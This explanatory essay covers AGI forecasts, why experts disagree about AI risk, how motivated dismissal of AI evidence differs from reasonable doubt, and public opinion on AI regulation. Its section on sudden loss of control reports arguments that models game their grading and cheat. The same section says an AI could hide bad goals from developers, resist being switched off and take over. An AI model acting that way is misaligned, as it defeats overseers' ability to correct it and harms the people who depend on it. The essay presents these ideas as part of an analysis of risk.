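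To count as AGI under this definition, a commercially available system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. An AI that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but did poorly as a head teacher would not qualify. A Nobel-level discovery requires only one success in one field, so someone could consistently expect such a discovery by 2030 and AGI in 2050.

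The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. An expert who gave the median answer to every question would see a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it comes before 2100, and so a 20% chance overall (0.8 × 0.25). The overall chance rises to 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% only in the late 2050s. Reports that "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore overstate the median expert's confidence. They also leave out the 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which is soon enough to concern a 30-year-old office worker.

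The panel's shorter-range forecasts give some reason to think these dates are too late. Panellists forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time, on METR's measure. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

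Panellists also forecast when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, and the median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, close to the existing trend, but going from 3.4 hours to eight by the middle of 2030 means doubling only about once every three years. The median expert apparently expected the trend to hold for eight months and then slow down abruptly. Shortages of money, chips or electricity could cause that, but forecasters who expected a slowdown in 2025 were wrong, and there is reason for some suspicion when forecasts always place the slowdown just after the next deadline.

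These answers also complicate Todd's ranking. Superforecasters, who have no special training in AI, gave slightly earlier dates than the experts on every question. Knowing about AI may help less than being willing to change one's mind. The Institute asked panellists twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.39 points for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public, although the public started lowest and so had the most room to rise.

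Experts and superforecasters expected more from AI than the public did, and they were also more optimistic about its effects. 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Experts who are less worried than the public therefore don't necessarily think AI is less capable. Their optimism also doesn't show that the public has exaggerated the danger, because people who are good at forecasting test scores may not be good at forecasting what a society will do with the technology.

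### Why people with the same evidence disagree about harm

Experts disagree far more about catastrophe than about test scores. Many have estimated p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). It calls them "guesstimates", and they don't share a deadline or definition, but differences in definition can't explain the whole range.

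Experts may disagree about the danger of AI partly because many of them have never studied the arguments for it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many highly skilled researchers had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, such as the claim that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Those who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control.

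Field's finding that experts who know more about AI safety worry more doesn't show whether they are right to worry. Some unconcerned experts would probably worry if they did the reading, since newcomers at Soares's Harvard talk raised their estimates more than people who already knew the subject. But worry also leads people to read about AI safety, and those who find the arguments silly stop early. This would produce the same correlation whether the specialists were right or wrong. People who can cast a horoscope presumably believe in astrology more than people who can't, and climate scientists worry about the climate more than most physicists do.

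*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each opinion into premises and labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value or a definition. The study then paired optimistic opinions with pessimistic ones to find root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers agreed on everything else.

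If people disagreed equally about everything, each kind of premise would make up the same share of root disagreements as of all premises. It didn't:

| Kind of premise | Extinction: share of premises | Extinction: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 29% | 40% | 29% | 38% |
| Forecast | 11% | 26% | 19% | 48% |
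| Current fact | 39% | 19% | 34% | 8% |
| Value | 17% | 11% | 16% | 7% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the current state of AI, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects powerful AI to emerge gradually and countermeasures to keep up, such as a personal AI assistant for everyone that blocks manipulative messages much as a spam filter does. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require hugely complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug, with no second chance after a failure. In terms of protection motivation theory, they agree about severity but disagree about vulnerability (how likely the harm is) and about whether any response would work.

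OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate some jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will find new work without government help. They also disagree about values, specifically how much is owed to people harmed by a transition that benefits people on average. Better data could narrow their disagreement about displaced workers, but not the one about values.

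Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and conversations about science naturally contain many undisputed facts. Speakers also leave their values unspoken much more often than their facts. The models tried to fill in these unspoken premises, but that involves guesswork. Two human reviewers checked how the models had extracted the arguments in 200 chains of reasoning, but they did not check how the models had classified the disagreements. The pairing also compares opinions from 2018 with opinions from 2026. AI changed so much in between that one might expect many disputes about current facts, so the low share of such disputes is more striking.

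The result suggests that another impressive demonstration of AI will do little to bring the two sides together, because they already mostly agree on what AI can do. Evidence about whether people can keep control of a capable system, or about how fast employers reorganise around one, is more relevant to their dispute.

### Slow change or a sudden loss of control

The best argument for expecting slow change accepts that AI is improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A hospital that buys a system that reads scans better than its radiologists still has to change its procedures, settle who is liable for errors, and persuade doctors and patients to trust the results, and each step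 can take years.

The record so far fits this argument. AI beat the forecasts on FrontierMath by a huge margin, yet it was helping with only about 6% of work tasks at the end of 2025. Specialists expect the pattern to continue. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked them to imagine rapid progress, with AI surpassing humans at many mental and physical tasks. Even then, they forecast serious but gradual change, with annual economic growth of around 4% and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050. This view implies low vulnerability in the near term, because capable AI would reach most people slowly, and high response efficacy, because slow change would leave time to notice harms and correct them.

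The argument that slow adoption limits the danger from AI is weakest for AI companies, which adopt AI faster than hospitals do. Anthropic's agents already work six hours for every hour its employees work. If that kind of research produced a dangerous system, slow adoption by other employers might offer little protection.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high, Forbes Australia reported. The argument starts from training, in which developers reward models for high scores. Scoring well is different from helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. Koçak and colleagues found that many podcast guests made a wider pessimistic case, that AI will outgrow human oversight and then pursue goals that have no place for humans.

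Optimists on the podcast answered that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because people design it and it did not evolve. That would be more convincing if AI did only what its designers intended, but some models cheat even though nobody designed them to. A better objection is that a takeover requires much more than cheating. The model would have to want control for its own sake or for some other goal, hide this from its developers, and defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Christiano's view therefore also depends on vulnerability and response efficacy, in this case on whether developers can detect and correct bad goals before a model is capable enough to resist.

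Both arguments could be correct, because AI could have modest effects on the economy until people lost control of it. Low unemployment in 2028 would support Kapoor and colleagues but would be at most weak evidence against Christiano. Even at the end of 2029, it might be unclear whether Christiano was right, because "high risk" doesn't specify a probability. If it means 30%, a takeover probably won't happen by then, but the warning could still have been reasonable.

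## How to tell motivated dismissal from reasonable doubt

Motivated dismissal means discounting a claim because its conclusion is unwelcome rather than because the evidence is weak. It is hard to detect because people who reject a claim for different reasons can sound alike. Someone who says "I don't believe it" about Christiano's warning may be protecting their peace of mind, or they may remember earlier predictions about AI that failed.

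### Three ways to reach the same answer

Suppose a company reports that its new model can maintain a bank's payment system without supervision. Three of the bank's programmers read the report, and each says there is a 27% chance that the claim is true. They all think the company would publish the report 90% of the time if the claim were true, but they differ in other ways:

| | Chance of the claim before reading | Chance the company would publish it if false | Answer by Bayes's rule | Stated answer |
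|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4% | 10% | 27% | 27% |
| Ben | 20% | 60% | 27% | 27% |
| Carla | 20% | 10% | 69% | 27% |

Ana, Ben and Carla each give the company's claim a 27% chance of being true, but for different reasons. Ana has watched several models fail on old code like the bank's, so the claim seemed unlikely to her from the start. Ben thinks the company exaggerates. For him, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 27%. Carla trusts the company and should have reached 69%, but she doesn't want to lose her job. Only Carla's dismissal is motivated, and a pollster who recorded just the three answers couldn't tell that.

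The political scientists Milton Lodge and Charles Taber described three habits of people who want to reach a particular conclusion. Such people look for information that agrees with it, rate evidence by whether it supports what they already think, and look for flaws in evidence that doesn't. Researchers who found these habits among people who doubt climate change usually called the habits motivated reasoning.

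James Druckman and Mary McGrath disputed this in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (2019). They argued that people who only want to be accurate may also read the sources they trust and check surprising results more carefully than routine ones, as a physicist would check a report of a signal travelling faster than light. A person who rejects a climate report may be defending their politics, or may honestly believe that climate scientists are unreliable. Most studies recorded the rejection without finding out which, so most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change also fits people trying to be accurate.

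Even if Ben updates honestly, he can reach a wrong answer, because he may be mistaken about the company. His distrust may also have begun as wishful thinking. If Carla spends a year reading only the company's critics, she could come to share Ben's beliefs and then reach 27% without any further self-deception. An hour-long experiment can't detect whether a motive shaped someone's beliefs years earlier.

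### Changing the label or the threat

Researchers can give everyone the same information, with the same stated accuracy, and tell only some of them that it came from AI. Any difference in their reactions must come from the label. But this test can't distinguish Ben from Carla, because someone who honestly distrusts AI will also react to the label.

A threat test can separate motivated dismissal from reasonable doubt. The researcher keeps the evidence and its source the same and changes only how threatening the conclusion is to the reader. Ana and Ben have no reason to change their answers, because their feelings about a conclusion have no bearing on whether it is true. Carla's answer should move towards 69% when the researcher removes the threat.

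A threat test works only if the threat gives readers no information about the evidence. Telling programmers at a bank that it is planning layoffs would frighten them, but it would also suggest that the bank's managers have seen the AI model work. The researcher needs to change something unrelated to the report the programmers are judging, such as how they feel about their own abilities.

### Doctors who discounted an AI result

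The best label test so far comes from medicine. For *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 primary care doctors in Denmark in late 2025. Each doctor read descriptions of six hypothetical patients who might have a urinary tract infection, and estimated each one's chance of infection before and after seeing a test result. The doctors were randomly assigned to see results from either a dipstick, a cheap urine test they use all the time, or an AI tool that predicted the result of a laboratory test from the patient's records.

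Both tests were said to give a positive result for 80% of infected patients and a negative result for 60% of uninfected ones. If a doctor put the chance of infection at 50%, a positive result from either test should raise that estimate to 67%, and a negative result should lower it to 25%.

The dipstick changed doctors' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the AI tool changed them by about 11. Much of the difference came from doctors who practically ignored the AI. About 34% of the doctors who saw its results changed their estimates by less than three points in most of the cases, compared with 7% of those who saw dipstick results.

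Huang and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The doctors had not overrated the dipstick, since their own estimates of its accuracy were slightly below the stated figures. They had also paid attention to those figures, since later in the survey they responded more strongly to a test with higher ones.

But the doctors may have had honest reasons to discount the AI. The tool was hypothetical, and a doctor could doubt that it would perform as described in their own clinic. Suppose a doctor thought it equally likely that the tool was as good as stated or that it was useless and gave 60% of patients a positive result whether or not they were infected. A positive result should then raise the doctor's estimate from 50% to only 58%, half the increase that would be warranted if the tool were certain to work as stated. So a doctor with no wish for the tool to fail could reasonably discount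 it more than the doctors did on average.

Doctors may also have adjusted their estimates less because the tool used the patient's medical history and dipstick result, and they had already seen some of this information. A careful doctor would avoid counting it twice. This probably explains little, though. In another part of the survey, the researchers told some doctors that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account, and those doctors adjusted their estimates for both results just as much as doctors who knew the two were independent.

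The doctors' responses don't look much like defensiveness either. After a positive AI result, they revised their estimates about as much as Bayes's rule requires. After a negative one, they revised them too little, apparently because they didn't realise that it was more informative. A doctor who wanted the AI to be wrong would have no obvious reason to reject only its negative results. The mistake still affected treatment, because doctors prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

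Doctors who ignored the tool tended to say they were sceptical of it or couldn't see how it worked, while those who used it mentioned its accuracy or the extra data. These explanations are useful but not conclusive, because a doctor protecting their status would also prefer to give a respectable reason. Ignoring the tool was unrelated to age or familiarity with generative AI. It was more common in clinics that still held many consultations by phone instead of email or video, which suggests a general reluctance to adopt new technology.

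Other experiments also found that honest beliefs affect how people judge AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw the judgements of either a more accurate or a less accurate AI. Those who saw the less accurate one agreed more strongly that AI performs worse than the average human. The difference was small, about a third of a standard deviation, but people who rejected AI regardless of the evidence would have shown no difference.

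Prior beliefs can also distort how people read a text. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) found that people who think AI can't reason overrated the logic of human writing, while people who think AI can reason overrated the logic of AI writing and were more critical of human arguments. One participant was dismayed to learn that AI had written the text they preferred. A low opinion of AI is a good reason to look for hidden errors in an AI's essay, but not to mark it down without finding any. The bias ran in both directions, so it probably came more from people's existing beliefs than from a shared wish to see AI fail.

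A 2015 experiment is harder to explain as honest updating. According to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), it found that people were especially averse to an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it perform, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Seeing it win should have made them trust it more, but they may have assumed, fairly for many algorithms in 2015, that it would keep repeating its mistakes while a person would learn from them.

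### Auditors who wrote about their own skills

*What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with Dutch auditors that came closer to testing for threat. According to the paper, audit firms are telling experienced staff that they need digital skills, which many of these auditors consider their weakest. The researchers suspected that AI-based advice reminds these auditors that their expertise is losing value.

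In the first experiment, experienced auditors wrote about the importance of either their strongest or their weakest professional skills. They then worked on an apparently unrelated case in which a client had valued an asset using an aggressive discount rate. A discount rate converts future income into today's money, and an aggressive one can make an asset look more valuable than it is. In every version of the case, a valuation specialist warned the auditors that the rate was aggressive. The versions differed only in whether the specialist had relied more or less on AI.

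Auditors who had written about their weakest skills discounted the warning when it relied heavily on AI, and they rated the specialist as less competent. As a result, these threatened auditors were more willing to accept the client's inflated valuation, although auditors are supposed to challenge such figures. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the warning.

Motivated dismissal predicts this pattern. What an auditor has just written about their own skills isn't evidence of whether the specialist is right, so it shouldn't change how an honest auditor weighs the advice. A bad mood can't easily explain the result, because it should have lowered opinions of all advice, including advice that relied little on AI.

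A more plausible innocent explanation is that writing about weak digital skills reminded auditors that they couldn't check an AI-based analysis, and it is sensible to be wary of advice one can't check. But that wariness would justify saying "I can't tell" rather than calling the specialist less competent. An auditor who knows little about data analysis also has more reason to defer to someone who knows a lot.

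The second experiment added a neutral group of auditors, who wrote about what they had seen on their way to work. Moone (2026) reports in *Study*, a University of Illinois article, that this group was meant to show how auditors react when nobody has boosted or threatened their confidence. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-based advice more weight than the neutral group did. The researchers think many auditors already feel inadequate because their firms keep telling them to learn new skills.

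Alternatively, writing about one's strengths may make people agreeable. The specialist's advice was sound in every version of the case, so we can't tell from the experiments whether confident auditors would also have accepted bad advice from AI. They should reject bad advice if confidence makes them more open to evidence, but accept it if confidence only makes them less critical.

It is also unclear whether the result surprised the researchers. In their 2026 article, they say they expected to find doubts about algorithms but did not expect the link to professional identity to be so deep. But in *Coping with changing skill requirements* (2025), an earlier version of the study, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues say they predicted that threatened auditors would be defensive. They may just be telling the story in a livelier way in the newer article, but the difference matters because a confirmed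 prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation thought of afterwards. Neither the article nor Moone's report gives the number of auditors or the size of the effects, and the same team ran both experiments.

In a survey that Peecher and colleagues cite, 88% of auditors thought AI tools risked undermining professional judgement. The experiments show that a threat to auditors' self-regard can add to their doubts about AI, but they don't show that it causes all of those doubts or that the auditors' opinion is wrong.

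### Art and ideas about human nature

Most other research on AI and identity concerns judgments that have no correct answer. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,708 people and found that people liked the same artwork less when they believed AI had made it. They argue that AI art threatens the idea that humans are special, because people saw artistic creativity as one of the last abilities unique to humans.

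In *Will people embrace AI art?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues found the same bias among young adults in China. In one study, 60 people rated 80 AI-made paintings, half labeled "Created by AI" and half labeled with an invented human painter's name. They rated the supposedly human paintings higher for creativity, beauty and refinement, and liked them more. When other people rated the paintings without labels, the two halves scored about the same.

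This shows that the label mattered, but not that anyone made a mistake. People value a letter from a friend more than an identical one from a marketing department, and they may value a painting partly because a person worked on it. Zhang and colleagues also found that ratings rose with the effort people thought had gone into a painting. The bias shrank when people used objective scientific criteria instead of artistic ones, as we would expect if people care who made a work mainly when they judge it as art.

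In another of their studies, the bias grew when the researchers led 120 participants to see AI as an existential threat. That fits the theory that people put down AI's work to defend human superiority. But people who have just been thinking about AI as a danger to humanity may simply like it less, and so like its paintings less, much as the affect heuristic would predict.

In five studies with 5,111 people, Santoro and Monin found that after learning about advances in AI, people see the qualities AI lacks as more essential to being human. They call this the AI effect. In the main experiment, according to Stanford's business school, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable abilities of trees, then rated how essential 20 attributes are to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to qualities such as personality, morality and relationships.

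A similar shift could help people dismiss evidence of AI's capabilities. Someone who once thought that writing good code took real intelligence might decide, after AI learned to do it, that real intelligence is about empathy. But the participants were giving an opinion about humans, and they could still have believed the article about AI. People can also raise the bar because they've learned something. If an AI passes a medical exam but can't run a clinic, it's reasonable to conclude that the exam measures less of a doctor's job than people thought.

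*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026), an abstract for a conference poster, comes closest to research on the denial of AI's abilities, but it is also the hardest work to evaluate. It reports ten studies of people who see relations between humans and AI as zero-sum, so that any gain for AI is a loss for humans. This belief made AI seem more threatening to human identity, and people responded with what Wang calls "competence denial" and "identification refusal". The effect was stronger when AI was superior and for tasks that humans and AI share, and weaker for dangerous tasks.

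The finding about superior AI could help separate motivated dismissal from reasonable doubt. Someone who doubts AI because it makes mistakes should doubt it less as it improves, whereas someone defending their identity might resist a better AI more. But the abstract doesn't give sample sizes or explain how Wang measured denial. If the studies mostly measured whether people wanted to use AI, resistance to a superior AI might come from people who accept its abilities and don't want it to replace them.

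### Rejecting AI's work is not denying the threat

None of these experiments shows that people deny AI could harm them. Huang and colleagues' doctors judged test results, and the auditors judged advice about one valuation. A doctor can ignore an AI tool's prediction and still expect AI to transform medicine or worry that it will make patients less safe.

Some people may reject AI's work because they take the threat from AI seriously. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, participants were more biased against AI paintings after AI came to seem more threatening. An illustrator who refuses to look at AI art may expect to lose their income to it within two years. In protection motivation theory's terms, that illustrator considers the threat highly severe and themselves highly vulnerable to it.

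Behaviour at work is also a poor guide to belief. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers could change their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation. They switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on it was private, but in only 26.2% when an evaluator could see it, and this lower reliance hurt their performance. The AI was the same either way, so some workers must have turned down advice they would have taken in private, probably because they didn't want to look dependent on it.

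There is a little evidence of wishful thinking about how widely people use AI. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) studied what people think of others who send them written messages. It compared participants' beliefs about AI use by people close to them with their beliefs about Americans in general, and found suggestive signs that people are motivated to underestimate AI use. They may find it upsetting to think that a chatbot wrote a friend's kind message. But people also know their friends better than they know the average American, so they may have good reasons for thinking their friends are different.

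To test whether the auditors' defensiveness affects how they judge the threat from AI, researchers could repeat the writing task and then show auditors an independent report on how well AI does audit work. They would ask the auditors how much of their own work AI could do by 2030 and how likely they are to lose their jobs. If motivated dismissal affects these judgments, auditors who wrote about their weak skills should give lower estimates than those who wrote about their strengths. They might instead give higher estimates, since people who feel inadequate may feel easier to replace. Researchers would also need a good and a bad version of the report, to check that confident auditors can tell them apart.

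Such an experiment would be better evidence than Ford's analysis of workers, which compared people who already differed in how much they used AI. But it would still cover only one motive, and others, such as party loyalty and dislike of the proposed remedy, might work differently.

### When the source has something to gain

Ben's distrust of the company could be reasonable. Companies that sell AI publish much of the evidence about its capabilities and some of the best-known warnings about its dangers. A warning that a product could threaten civilisation also implies that the product is very powerful, which may appeal to investors. Critics therefore often dismiss such warnings as hype.

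A source's interest matters to the extent that it makes a false claim more likely. In the example, Ben and Carla differed only in how often they thought the company would publish the claim if it were false. Raising that from 10% to 60% lowered the right answer from 69% to 27%. At 90%, the company would be just as likely to publish a false claim as a true one, so the report would be no evidence either way and the right answer would be 20%, where both programmers started. Someone who becomes more confident that AI is weak each time a company calls it strong has usually overcorrected for the company's interest.

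A company's self-interest should count most against its claims when it chooses what to measure and outsiders can't check the result. Anthropic's figure for the share of its code that Claude writes is an example, since only Anthropic can see all the code. The risk of a lawsuit makes an invented number unlikely, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing the most flattering measure.

What someone stands to gain from a claim should count for little when anyone competent can check it. An AI company has a lot to gain from solving a famous maths problem, but whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on why someone published it. The same goes for tests that an independent group designs and runs, unless the company can influence which results the group publishes.

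An admission that hurts the company making it deserves more weight than a boast. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes OpenAI's admission in February 2026 that this well-known programming benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Companies had often advertised their scores on the benchmark, so the admission made some of those scores, including OpenAI's, look less impressive. But OpenAI was not giving up much, since its rivals had high scores too.

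Sceptics can fairly cite this as a reason to distrust benchmarks, but the two flaws distort scores in opposite directions. Suppose a model can really solve 70 of 100 problems. If it remembers the answers to another 10 from training, its score rises to 80. If the tests then reject 15 of its correct solutions, its score falls to 65, below the 70 it can really solve. A broken test is a reason to ignore its scores and look for a better test, not to assume that the model is worse than its score.

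Failed predictions are another good reason for doubt. Four of the five famous forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by August predicted too much too soon. With so few cases, a common rule of thumb is to add one success and one failure before calculating the success rate, which gives (1 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or 29%. Someone who knows nothing else about the next bold forecast might start by giving it about that chance of coming true. But most experts and superforecasters in Todd's comparison had been too cautious, so a panel's forecast shouldn't be discounted as much as an excited chief executive's. Failed forecasts are also weak evidence about a test that AI has already passed.

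It is harder to judge how much to discount a company's warnings of catastrophe, because it is unclear what the company gains from them. The warnings might attract investors, and any strict rules that follow might hurt small competitors more than large companies. But warnings also invite regulation and lawsuits, and frighten customers. Most industries play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did for decades. An AI company has an obvious interest in reassuring the public, so its reassurances deserve at least as much suspicion as its warnings.

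It usually helps more to ask whether people with nothing to sell give the same warnings and whether any real incidents have occurred. The conservatives in Engagious's groups were reasonable in this respect. Warnings from AI executives didn't convince them, but an account of a real incident seemed to persuade many people. If they had been determined to dismiss the threat, that account probably wouldn't have made much difference.

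### Signs of a motive, and what else could explain them

Motives can also make people believe too much. An investor in AI companies may welcome every report of progress, and so may a campaigner who has spent years warning about it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites a 2026 study in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident, so overestimating AI can do as much harm as underestimating it. The same tests apply. If a campaigner accepts an alarming report and rejects an equally careful but reassuring one, they may have a motive or good reasons to trust one source more.

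Each sign below is weak evidence of a motive until the innocent explanation has been ruled out.

| Sign | Innocent explanation to rule out first |
|---|---|
| They give AI less weight than a familiar source with the same stated accuracy. | They have used the familiar source for years and doubt that the AI's figures will hold in practice. |
| Their view of a report changes when they feel threatened, although the report is the same. | The threat came with new information, such as layoffs that suggest the AI works. |
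| They raise the bar each time AI clears it. | AI passed the test but still can't do the job, so the test was a poor measure. |
| They accuse every source of hype, including independent ones. | The independent sources rely on the company's own data or money. |
| They pick apart unwelcome reports and accept welcome ones unread. | The unwelcome reports contradict more of what they have good reason to believe. |
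| They resist AI more as it gets better. | They accept that it is better and don't want it to replace them. |
| They dismiss AI in front of colleagues. | They use it in private and don't want to look dependent on it. |

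## What people think can be done about AI

A person can believe a report about AI, see that it threatens them, and still do nothing because they can't think of anything that would help. In protection motivation theory, people's judgement of their possible responses is called coping appraisal. Pollsters often ask Americans how worried they are about AI, but seldom whether they think anything could reduce the danger. Research on other threats suggests that their answers would help predict what they do.

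### How well efficacy predicts action

Two teams reviewed the research on protection motivation theory in 2000. Both found that people's judgement of how well they could cope with a threat predicted their behaviour better than their judgement of the threat itself. Floyd, Prentice-Dunn and Rogers, in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Protection Motivation Theory*, combined 65 studies with about 30,000 participants. Self-efficacy, people's confidence that they can take a protective action, had the largest effect, at 0.88 standard deviations. Response efficacy, their belief that the action works, followed at 0.54. The perceived severity of the threat and people's perceived vulnerability to it each had an effect of about 0.4.

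*Prediction and Intervention in Health-Related Behavior*, by Milne, Sheeran and Orbell, reports how strongly each belief correlated with what people intended to do. The correlation was 0.33 for self-efficacy, 0.29 for response efficacy and −0.34 for response cost, but only 0.16 for vulnerability and 0.10 for severity. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in people's intentions that the belief accounts for, which is about 11% for self-efficacy and about 1% for severity.

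Perceived severity may predict behavior poorly partly because people agree about it. Nearly everyone thinks lung cancer is terrible, so that belief can't explain why some smokers quit and others don't. Self-efficacy may also seem to matter more than it does, because people who already exercise regularly have good reason to say that they can. People agree that human extinction from AI would be terrible, but their estimates of its probability run from almost zero to almost 100%, so perceived vulnerability could matter more for AI than it does for smoking.

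Results for climate change are similar, with a larger role for emotion. Van Valkengoed and Steg (2019), in *Meta-analyses of factors motivating climate change adaptation behaviour*, reviewed studies of why people prepare for floods, heat and other hazards. Both kinds of efficacy were among the strongest predictors of preparation, along with negative feelings about the hazard and the belief that other people were preparing. Knowledge and past experience were relatively weak predictors.

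Researchers disagreed about whether fear or efficacy mattered more in the pandemic. Harper, Satchell and colleagues (2020), in *Functional Fear Predicts Public Health Compliance in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 324 people in Britain and found that fear of the virus was the only thing that predicted whether they kept their distance and washed their hands more. But they compared fear mainly with personality, politics, moral views and mood, so their result doesn't show that fear matters more than efficacy. Jørgensen, Bor and Petersen (2021) included efficacy in *Compliance without fear*, a study of eight Western democracies during the first wave. They concluded that people complied mainly because they felt they knew what to do and could do it, and that governments didn't need to frighten them.

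Both findings are compatible with Witte's model, in which frightened people try to control the danger if they trust the remedy. In spring 2020, governments told people that the remedy was to stay at home, and most could do so. Fear of AI may not lead to action in the same way, because nobody has given the public an equally clear instruction.

People can prepare for job loss themselves, by retraining or saving more money, so the findings on self-efficacy probably apply fairly well. Individuals have no such remedy for a loss of control over AI, so the closest thing to a measure of coping appraisal is whether people support proposals for companies and governments to act, and whether they think the proposals would work.

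### What Americans want done

In September 2026, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Most (91%) thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% thought companies should slow down.

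CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

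A proposal's wording probably affects how much support it gets. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI. That is about 20 points below the support Quinnipiac found for independent safety standards, although the two polls surveyed different groups of people. Some people may like the idea of a standard but not want the government to set it.

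Quinnipiac did better than many pollsters by mentioning a drawback, slower development. But it didn't ask people to accept a drawback they would notice, such as paying more for a chatbot or waiting longer for a new drug. Support was 86% in the phone poll, but it could be much lower after a year of advertising against a particular bill.

Support for political action on AI can shrink when people have to do something themselves. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, surveyed in October and November 2024. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions about it (one optimistic about the technology, one pessimistic and one balanced). At the end of the survey, participants could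 click through to Change.org and sign the petition they had chosen, but only about 3% of the full sample did.

Response cost could explain much of that drop, because people had just finished a long survey, and signing meant visiting another website and giving their name. The researchers didn't ask whether people expected a petition to achieve anything, so nobody can tell how much of the drop was due to low response efficacy.

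Before asking these questions, the researchers showed some participants a statement by a fictitious politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. The balanced version combined elements of both. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but it didn't make people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign by 3 and 3.5 points, respectively.

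Perhaps people see less need to act themselves when a politician promises to deal with a problem. The pessimistic statement also contained a promise, but it may have frightened people enough to cancel the promise's effect. This is a guess, since Battiston and colleagues did not vary the threat and the promise separately. When the researchers contacted 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted.

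### Whether anyone could make a rule work

Most Americans want rules for AI, but they doubt that the government or companies will handle it well. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. It also found that 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

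Pew and Quinnipiac surveyed different people seven months apart, but if both results held for the same people, at least 53% of Americans (86 + 67 − 100) would want safety standards and also doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. Someone can consistently hold both views. They might trust independent testers more than officials, or think that a rule with a one-in-five chance of preventing a disaster is still worth having. But they might not spend their free time campaigning for a rule that will probably fail.

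Belief in a collective response (collective efficacy) depends partly on trust. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 US survey and found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development and banning some kinds of AI, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Those who saw more risk in AI also wanted more regulation.

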